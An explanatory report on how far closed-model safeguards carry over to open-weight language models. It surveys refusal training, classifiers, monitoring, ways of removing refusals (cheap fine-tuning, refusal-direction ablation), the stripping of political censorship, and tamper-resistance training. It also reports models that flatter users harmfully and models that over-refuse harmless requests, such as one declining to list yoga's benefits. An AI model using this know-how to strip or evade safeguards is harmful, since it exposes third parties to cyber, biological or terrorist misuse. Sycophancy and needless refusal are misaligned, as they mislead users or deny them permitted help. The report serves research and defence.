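# Can the safeguards of closed AI models restrict open-weight models?

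## What closed models block, and which blocks travel with downloaded weights

A large language model produces text, computer code and other output by running its input through a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which fit in an ordinary file, and anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights in 60.8 gibibytes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest published models are much larger. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in the class of models with three trillion parameters, or weights. It is about 25 times the size of gpt-oss-120b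 and needs server hardware to run.

A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers, but not the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter standard that also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

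Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, keeps that term for releases that include the training code and data under a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because their licence restricts use and Meta published the code for running them but not for training them. The distinction matters for reproducing a model, but much less for safeguards, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

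According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping frontier models closed, while NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face favour openness. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss. Open weights let researchers with little money study and build on models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and they let hospitals and law firms keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues judge that for models too weak to be dangerous, such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

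A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but copies that people saved or re-uploaded remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

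### The layers, and where each one runs

Developers of closed models stack several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that in 2025 skilled attackers who had ten tries still got past a model's defences about half the time. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and failed independently, one request in a thousand would get past all three. With only one layer left, one in ten would get through. Real layers do not fail independently, since a wording that gets past one may well get past the next. The gain from stacking is therefore smaller than in this example, but it is why losing the outer layers matters even when the inner one survives.

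The innermost layer is refusal training. After the main training run, the developer trains the model further to decline certain requests and withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a safeguard). This training changes the weights, so its effects travel with them. Refusal training can be fairly strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for the closed model GPT-6 Astra on a set of jailbreak tests in cybersecurity, against 59% for its predecessor. The model still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve, and a person who holds the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. They can stop a model from refusing through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or refusal ablation (a direct change to the weights or internal signals). Gaps in a model's knowledge are also present in every copy, so developers can filter dangerous material out of the training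 data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with hazardous biological knowledge.

Everything else on the list is outside the weights. The simplest example is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places before each conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how its model Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in tests on Anthropic's chat site. Someone who runs a private copy of a model can write their own system prompt or leave it empty.

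Closed models rely more heavily on classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for two configurations of one model, describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one is triggered, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards), although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read a model's internal signals as it works. All of these classifiers run on the provider's servers. Casper and colleagues note that developers can usefully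 publish filters alongside open weights, but that users can trivially disable them. Such filters therefore help only when whoever runs the model wants them, as a business might to keep its own product out of trouble.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, for the general public, has stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos, which vetted organisations can apply to use, relaxes some of them. The same is true of the November versions described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the weights ever became public, people would download a model much closer to Mythos than to Fable, without the safeguards that, in Anthropic's judgement, make Fable fit for general release. The model would still refuse some harmful requests, since Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often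 as other recent Claude models did.

The division between Fable and Mythos depends on knowing who the user is. Anthropic runs verification programmes for life scientists and security professionals, and OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for testers and members of a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also treats some accounts as higher-risk, and for these the model refuses a broader range of requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to adjust how much it refuses, so that ability would travel with the weights. The judgement that a particular user is risky comes from OpenAI's service, which a private copy would run without.

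Monitoring catches abuse that the instant checks miss. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests, and OpenAI searches past use for abuse and disrupts the people behind it. Once weights are public, there is no central log to search. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer then loses the ability to see how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse, and trace an incident to its source. Watermarks and hidden fingerprints can restore a little of this ability, but they are harder to maintain in open weights than behind an API.

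The developer of a closed model can also change its safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. Such changes reach every user at once, whether they loosen a block or tighten it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version too, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. As a last resort, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government directive, and later announced Fable 5's return in *Redeploying Fable 5*. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

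| Safeguard | Where it runs | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Travels, but the holder can weaken or remove it |
| System prompt | Text that the service adds | The user writes a new one, or none |
| Classifiers | Separate programs on the provider's servers | Absent unless the user installs some |
| Account checks and tiered access | The provider's account system | No account, so no tiers |
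| Usage monitoring | The provider's logs | The developer sees nothing |
| Later updates | The provider's servers, for all users at once | Each user decides whether to adopt them |
| Withdrawal | The provider's servers | Existing copies keep working |

Tse and colleagues also conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once weights are released, and that the remaining risk depends largely on whether it survives further training. One reason to trust their framework here is that Z.AI, a Chinese company and one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models and has no commercial reason to understate how well they can be protected.

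### Safeguards or censorship

People who dislike these blocks often call them censorship, and many others now use similar language. Even Tse and colleagues call model variants without the safeguards "uncensored".

The complaint has some substance. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that its classifiers were stricter than ideal. Interconnects' commentary on the launch, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. It objected mainly to a restriction on using the model to develop competing frontier models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the same restriction, which originally made the model less useful for such work without telling the user. Anthropic then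 replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model, according to the revision notes in the launch system card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. The episode helps explain the distrust, because a user who runs into a hidden limit cannot tell whether it protects the public or the company's lead.

On the other side, a cyberattack or a pathogen would hurt people who have no part in the conversation, and a model can give much more help than a search engine. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Refusing to do that for a stranger does not seem like an attack on free expression.

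From here on, *safeguard* means anything meant to stop a model from helping with a harmful use, even if it is badly aimed. *Political censorship* means training or filtering a model to keep it from discussing topics that a government disfavours. The two differ in purpose but often use the same mechanism, since refusal training works on any subject the trainer picks. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to discuss politics freely may therefore also make it more likely to discuss weapons.

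### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a closed service built like Fable 5's for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. The person needs an account. A classifier reads the request, and if it recognises an attack, a weaker model with its own refusal training handles the request instead of the strongest one. The provider keeps the exchange for 30 days and can connect it with earlier requests that looked innocent on their own. The person may still find a wording that works, but once the provider notices, it can close the gap for everyone.

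Suppose the same person now sends the request to an open-weight model on a private machine. There is no account, and no classifier unless the person has installed one. The model may well refuse, because its refusal training is part of the downloaded weights. But the person can reword the request as often as they like without anyone monitoring the attempts, or download a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals. Tse and colleagues consider this sharing more important than the skill of any single group, because once one capable team removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, ordinary users only have to download it.

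This already happens on a large scale. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The count of text models doesn't measure the harm done with them. The finding about image generators is evidence of actual abuse, but it concerns a different kind of model.

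Few people can run a three-trillion-parameter model at home, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. Everyone else will probably reach such a model through an inference provider, a company that runs it and sells access. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot's plan to publish the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 would let other organisations host and modify the model. These hosts can choose to restore filters and account checks.

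### Three questions in one

Whether closed models' safeguards can restrict open-weight models is partly a technical question: can a developer build comparable protection into the weights, and will it stay there? The answer is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removing them expensive. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe filtering training data as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than adding defences later, though filtering may weaken some useful abilities. They also consider the real-world value of all such methods a key gap in the evidence, because testers still cannot reliably measure how robust a safeguard is.

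Fable's classifiers apply only to people who use Fable, but they could still affect open models indirectly. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic blocks suspected distillation, arguing that it could spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards. How much this limits open-weight models depends partly on how quickly their developers would reach those abilities without distillation. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

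The remaining options are law and infrastructure: conditions on publication, duties for the sites and hosts that distribute models, and controls on trade and chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open weights, on its own, pushes the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption rather than centrifuges, because anyone can copy the files instantly, and therefore proposes moving control to the hardware. Hardware control is plausible for a model that needs a room full of servers, but much less so for one that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

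## Why trained-in refusals can be removed from open weights

Refusal training mainly changes how a model responds to questions about chemistry, software or explosives. What the model learned about these subjects in the main training run stays in the weights. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to change behavior the model learned fairly late in training, and doesn't have to teach it anything dangerous, which would be slow and expensive.

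Experiments on models' internals support this picture. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, divides a model's handling of a sensitive subject into detecting it, selecting a type of response, and writing the response. Altering the signals behind the selection changed what models answered, but they could still detect the subject. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) similarly found separate signals for recognising that a request is harmful and for refusing it. Some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal, so the model still detects the harm but complies.

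*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) also cites work that calls current safety training "shallow" because it acts mainly on the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer. Refusal is harder to remove when training spreads it over more of the answer, and researchers are testing this approach along with other defences.

### Cheap fine-tuning in 2023

In 2023 several teams showed that a little fine-tuning can undo refusals. Qi and colleagues removed a commercial model's safety behaviour with ten adversarial examples, for a few dollars, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article by Hadley (2026) in *CTC Sentinel*. Lermen and colleagues cut the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to about 1%, using a single graphics card and less than $200. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists further cases, including one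 team that needed about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues also found that harmless training data could weaken refusals, so a business that adapts a model may weaken its safeguards by accident.

Qi and colleagues altered a closed model through its vendor's paid fine-tuning service. The vendor could therefore still detect a harmful fine-tuning job and revoke the customer's access to the resulting model.

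These prices are for 2023 models, and fine-tuning a three-trillion-parameter model takes far more than one graphics card. Even so, removing the refusals cost a tiny fraction of what training the model cost. Research on how models represent refusal has since helped explain why.

### One direction or several

As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, its internal signals. Each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a feature of the text, such as its language or sentiment. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of 13 open-weight chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, has a direction that corresponds to refusing.

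The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but largely stopped refusing once the researchers erased the direction. When the researchers strengthened it instead, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction was therefore both necessary for refusal and enough to produce it. The researchers could also make the erasure permanent by editing the weights, without any examples of harmful answers, and reported little effect on the models' other abilities.

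How well this worked depended partly on the system prompt. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the altered 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 23% when given its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 80% without a system prompt. Alibaba's Qwen model of the same size complied with 79% with its default system prompt and 75% without one. Whoever holds the weights also controls the system prompt, so the 80% figure for Llama is the relevant one for open-weight models.

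In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions in the same model that control refusal independently of one another, so the idea of a single direction was too simple. They also found "concept cones", each built from a few basic directions. Any mixture of these in positive amounts also controls refusal, so there are infinitely many such directions. The team counted two directions as independent only if interfering with one left the other unaffected, because even directions at right angles can affect each other as signals pass through the model.

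In practice, refusal seems no harder to remove than Arditi and colleagues thought, even though one mechanism could stand in for another. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suppressed refusals about as well as the earlier kind and did less damage to the model's other behavior. On a test of truthfulness, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unaltered, 52.8 after the researchers erased the older kind of direction, and 56.7 after they erased their own kind. Understanding refusal better therefore helps both people who want to strengthen it and people who want to remove it with less damage to the model.

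Models also refuse for different reasons, such as when a request is unsafe or too vague, or when they lack the ability to fulfill it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, with the safety-related ones close together. Yet strengthening or weakening any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused overall. The paper proposes that all the groups share a core of refusal signals, while other signals specific to each group shape the style of the refusal. If so, removing one kind of refusal without disturbing the rest should be difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

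### From 72 billion parameters to a trillion

Hadetskyi and colleagues attempted this mainly on Moonshot's Kimi K2, a much larger model with one trillion parameters. They work for Cracken AI, a company that wants a model for authorised offensive security, which means attacking computer systems with permission, so they tried to remove refusals in cybersecurity and keep the others.

On the team's own prompts, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. It still refused every request for explicit content and 88% of those for misinformation, but only 44% of those that would violate someone's privacy. The separation between targeted and untargeted requests was much less clean on prompts from public benchmarks, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51%. Refusals of chemical and biological requests, which the team had not targeted, fell from 100% to 88%.

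The public benchmarks are probably the better guide, because the team had developed its approach around cybersecurity prompts that it wrote itself. It also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which shows whether a model declined but not whether its answer was useful. Anyone who doesn't care about keeping the other refusals could already use publicly available versions of Kimi K2 that, according to the same team, refuse at most 20% of requests in any category.

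The team then gave 24 models, from ten developers, the same standard treatment. Mistral Large and GLM 4.7 barely changed, while several others lost refusals in every category. Refusals of cybercrime requests fell by an average of only 15.5 percentage points across the 24 models. Model size did not predict the result, and the type of safety training and the architecture were better predictors. In the largest models, refusal depended on signals spread across many layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues had needed only a few.

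These results show that some models resist a standard method, but not how they would fare against someone who adapts the method to them, as the team had done for Kimi K2. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared newer open-weight models with their predecessors in five pairs, using two classes of removal method. Under one class, the newer OLMo model kept 37 percentage points more refusals than the older one. Under the other class, that advantage disappeared, and the newer Gemma model kept 26 points fewer than its predecessor. Only four of the ten comparisons showed a clear difference, three in favour of the newer model and one against it. Newer models are therefore sometimes harder to strip of their refusals, but a developer cannot infer general resistance from a model's resistance to one method.

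There is much less evidence about the newest very large models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight systems within days of release, but also that no major developer had published an attempt to do this to its own model. Kimi K3 may have less to remove, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits.

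### What else changes

Removing refusals does not ruin a model's performance on ordinary tests of knowledge, so that kind of damage does not act as a safeguard. Hadetskyi and colleagues gave all their altered models a sample of questions from a broad academic exam. The largest drop was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most scores moved by 0.006 or less.

Such tests measure a model's knowledge and reveal little about how it makes judgements. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) measured judgement by having models predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. It compared a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba with versions of them from which someone else had removed the refusals. The models received the same briefings, with all other conditions also kept the same, and made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks. The task was harmless and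 no model refused it, so any difference had to be a side effect of removing the refusals.

The altered versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma pair and 7.4 points in the Qwen pair. They used fewer words of doubt when they had to write a sentence against their own decision. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose clearly for Qwen. None of the models had any skill at picking stocks. The altered Gemma appeared to make more money in rising weeks, but only because it had bet more heavily on a rise, and it lost more when the market fell.

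This is a draft by one independent researcher, and both altered models came from the same publisher, so that publisher's methods may explain some of the effect. Fafuła discarded one full set of results because the altered Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. An earlier pilot had also produced a striking result that disappeared in the cleaner test. People who download a modified model may likewise get unintended changes along with the intended ones.

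The side effects of removing refusals matter most to a company that relies on a model without its refusals for decisions. They would do little to deter someone who wants a harmful answer and doesn't mind if it is a little overconfident.

### Intact and stripped models in a terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism has tried to measure what refusals achieve in practice. Its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark sends models requests for help with terrorism and grades the answers. *Guardrails Under Test* reports on a pilot that collected nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up or jailbreak. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

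The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, so counting refusal phrases would have overstated their safety. About a third of all responses gave help that an ordinary web search would not. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

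Compliance with the same technical request rose from 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The article attributes this to an unresolved conflict in safety training between helping legitimate researchers and refusing malicious users. A model that sees only one message cannot check which kind of user sent it. The account checks described earlier give closed services some way to check, but the pilot did not test them.

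Two of the 27 models were stripped versions published by third parties, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The overall figures include both, so they slightly understate how often intact models refuse. If every model answered about the same number of prompts, leaving out those two would raise the outright refusal rate from 57% to roughly 61%.

Among unmodified models, the pilot found no split in safety between open and closed. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The pilot's four closed models are too few for a firm comparison, but the ranking fits the rest of the evidence that open-weight developers can train models to refuse as well as closed developers can, and that their difficulty begins when other people change the weights.

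Hadley is executive director of Tech Against Terrorism and directs the benchmark. The article argues for more testing of this kind by specialists in particular threats, and for duties on the companies that host models. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, the press release for the results, describes the project as independent and self-funded. The percentages are best read as a first estimate from an organisation with a stake in the subject, but the gap between intact and stripped models is large enough that it would remain even with a good deal of error in the grading.

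### Political censorship as a test case

Many Chinese open-weight models avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Taiwan and the treatment of Uyghurs. Developers train in much of this censorship the same way they train in safeguards. People have openly tried to remove it and have published detailed results, which researchers are more reluctant to do with safeguards on weapons knowledge. These attempts are therefore unusually good evidence of how completely a trained-in restriction can be removed.

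Some of the censorship is part of the hosted service and is not included in the released weights. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put financial questions to eight models from Chinese providers and counted 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The study attributes such refusals to the combination of model and access route, because an intermediary can hide a provider's filter. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help to spread political messages, also traced some refusals to the provider. It warns that censorship can be mistaken for safety, since a model that avoids discussing Chinese politics altogether will score well on a test of refusing propaganda.

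Some of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is in the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the model censored political questions even when people ran it privately. In a test with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 topics. It rarely refused openly. In a larger set of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, 97% of the answers were stock statements favourable to China.

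US government evaluations support this. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and named censorship as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. On politically sensitive questions, the models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as US models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a developer who tests a model in one language can easily miss what it does in another.

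The effect also extends to topics outside China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* asked models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese government messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter.

### What retraining removed

The best-known attempt to remove trained-in refusals is R1 1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity released in 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reports in *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, that it checked the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and that the model reasons as well as the original.

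Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 prompts to Perplexity's R1 1776 and found no censored answers. They also compared its answers with those of the original R1, which they had induced to respond. Two AI judges picked the more accurate answer in each pair, and they chose R1 1776's only 42% and 38% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The margin is uncertain because the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with their own method and AI judges make mistakes. Still, a test that only counts refusals can't detect wrong answers from a model that answers freely.

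A smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics when compressed but none of them in full precision, according to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025). The compressed version stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, as operators often do to run models more cheaply. Perplexity had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one to customers, as one of its engineers confirmed. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

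Compression adds no new training, so the censorship must still have been recoverable from the retrained weights. Perplexity's retraining seems to have suppressed it without erasing it, much as refusal training suppresses dangerous knowledge. This is limited evidence from one model, but it suggests that late training is shallow whether it adds refusals or removes them.

| Version of R1 | What testers found |
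|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | Censored every test question on 66 of 96 sensitive topics (Naseh and colleagues) |
| Smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | Censored 0.15% to 0.30% of 10,030 prompts (Naseh and colleagues) |
| R1 1776, through Perplexity's service | Censored none of the 10,030, with some loss of accuracy (Naseh and colleagues) |
| R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, full precision | Answered on all ten groups of topics that the compressed version refused (Rager and colleagues) |
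| R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 8 bits | Refused on those ten groups (Rager and colleagues) |

The smaller models in the table lost nearly all the censorship, though no one was trying to remove it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a similar result from the company CTGT, which trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit the censorship. CTGT could not explain why, and it tested one pair of models on 152 pairs of prompts.

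Naseh and colleagues offer a likely reason. When they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and did about as well as before in mathematics. A model apparently learns to censor from even a few examples in its training data, and mostly does not without them.

Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model refused a wide range of political topics, while Naseh and colleagues measured almost no censorship in what appears to be the same model. Rager's team searched for topics on which the model refused at least half of a handful of requests. They also counted it as a refusal when the model declined to write such requests. Naseh's team reused questions that the full R1 had censored. A claim that a model is free of censorship therefore depends heavily on how the testers looked for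 it.

### What stays when the refusals go

Outright refusals are the easiest part to remove and to count. Frank found that refusals of political questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations of one Chinese model family, while the models increasingly steered their answers towards the official line. Anyone who checked only for refusals would have concluded that the censorship had gone. A single AI judge produced the steering scores, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

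False answers are harder to eliminate than refusals. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions that the models usually answered falsely but sometimes correctly, a sign that they contained the facts. The researchers tried a range of methods to elicit those facts, including using versions of the models without refusals. Several methods made the answers considerably more truthful, and the strongest also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek R1, but none eliminated false answers. The researchers had avoided questions that the models always refuse, and they expect that removing refusals would work much better on those.

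Frank also directly erased the signal for political sensitivity in four small models. Three then gave accurate answers. The fourth invented events in 72% of its answers, apparently because its factual knowledge and its censorship were entangled. One of the four came from Microsoft, so the sample includes only three Chinese models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar view of R1, whose censorship it regards as changeable but not cleanly separable from the rest of the model.

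Whether someone can remove political censorship and leave the safeguards against misuse in place depends on the model. Some prompts can trigger both kinds of refusal. When Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, OpenAI's o3-mini declined about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. Frank compared the directions for political sensitivity and safety refusals inside several models, using a measure on which 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In models from three developers the value was about 0.05, so a careful person could probably remove the censorship and keep most of the safeguards. In a fourth developer's model it reached 0.93 in the early layers, so trying to remove the censorship would probably weaken the safeguards too.

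## Training methods meant to make safeguards resist tampering

Ordinary refusal training doesn't account for later changes to a model's weights, so a short run of fine-tuning can undo it. Tamper-resistance training aims to make a model that still refuses, or still lacks some dangerous knowledge, after an attacker has changed its weights.

In this research, a defender releases a model with a safeguard, and an attacker with full access to the weights tries to undo it within some computing budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) defines a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. The model must also keep its ordinary abilities, because otherwise overwriting the weights with noise would count as a defense. The paper assumes that no attacker will use a significant fraction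 of the compute of the original training run, since such an attacker could train a model without safeguards anyway. That leaves a very wide range of budgets, and the experiments so far cover only the low end.

### TAR puts an attacker inside the training loop

The team's method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, the team used one that pushes the model's internal signals towards random values when it reads hazardous text. The main training then repeats four steps:

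1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps (small updates to the weights), as an attacker would.
2. Test the attacked copy on harmful material and measure how dangerous it has become.
3. Work out which change to the weights would make the attacked copy safer, and which change would preserve the original model's performance on ordinary text.
4. Apply a weighted sum of the two changes to the original weights, then begin again with another attack.

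The team ran 750 of these rounds for dangerous knowledge and 100 for refusals. As a formula, the developer looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

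θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over attacks drawn from 𝒜, the set of training attacks. The first loss, labelled TR for tamper resistance, is high when the attacked model does badly on safety, as measured on the harmful dataset. The second loss is high when the unattacked model has become worse on ordinary text. The two λs set how much each goal counts. For biology and cybersecurity, the team set the λ for tamper resistance to 4 and the λ for ordinary ability to 1.

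How well TAR works depends heavily on how the first loss measures safety. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. Models trained that way produced a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, but the error then fell quickly. TAR instead rewards entropy, which means that after the attack the model should still spread its predictions widely over the possible next words of a hazardous text. This kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, the loss measures whether the attacked model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

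The second loss has two parts. One is the usual error in predicting the next word of ordinary text. The other is the squared distance between the model's internal signals on that text and those from before the loop began, which helps limit TAR's effect on anything unrelated to the safeguard.

It would take a great deal of computation to calculate exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the result 64 attack steps later, so TAR uses an approximation. It finds the change that would improve the attacked copy and applies that same change to the original. This makes the method practical on eight data-centre graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, although the team says larger models still pose a computing problem.

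### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The team tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. The TAR model averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, while models with four other defences averaged between 61% and 66%. In chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR models averaged below 29%.

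TAR held up on average but failed against some attacks. Six of the 26 brought the biology score back above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It improved refusals much less than knowledge restriction. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against ordinary refusal training. People could still adapt the defended model to harmless work. Fine-tuning on economics raised its economics score by five points and its biology weapons score by only two.

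In the abstract of their paper's first version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". That version described 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. The published version refers to hundreds of steps in its abstract, and its attacks run for 500 steps by default.

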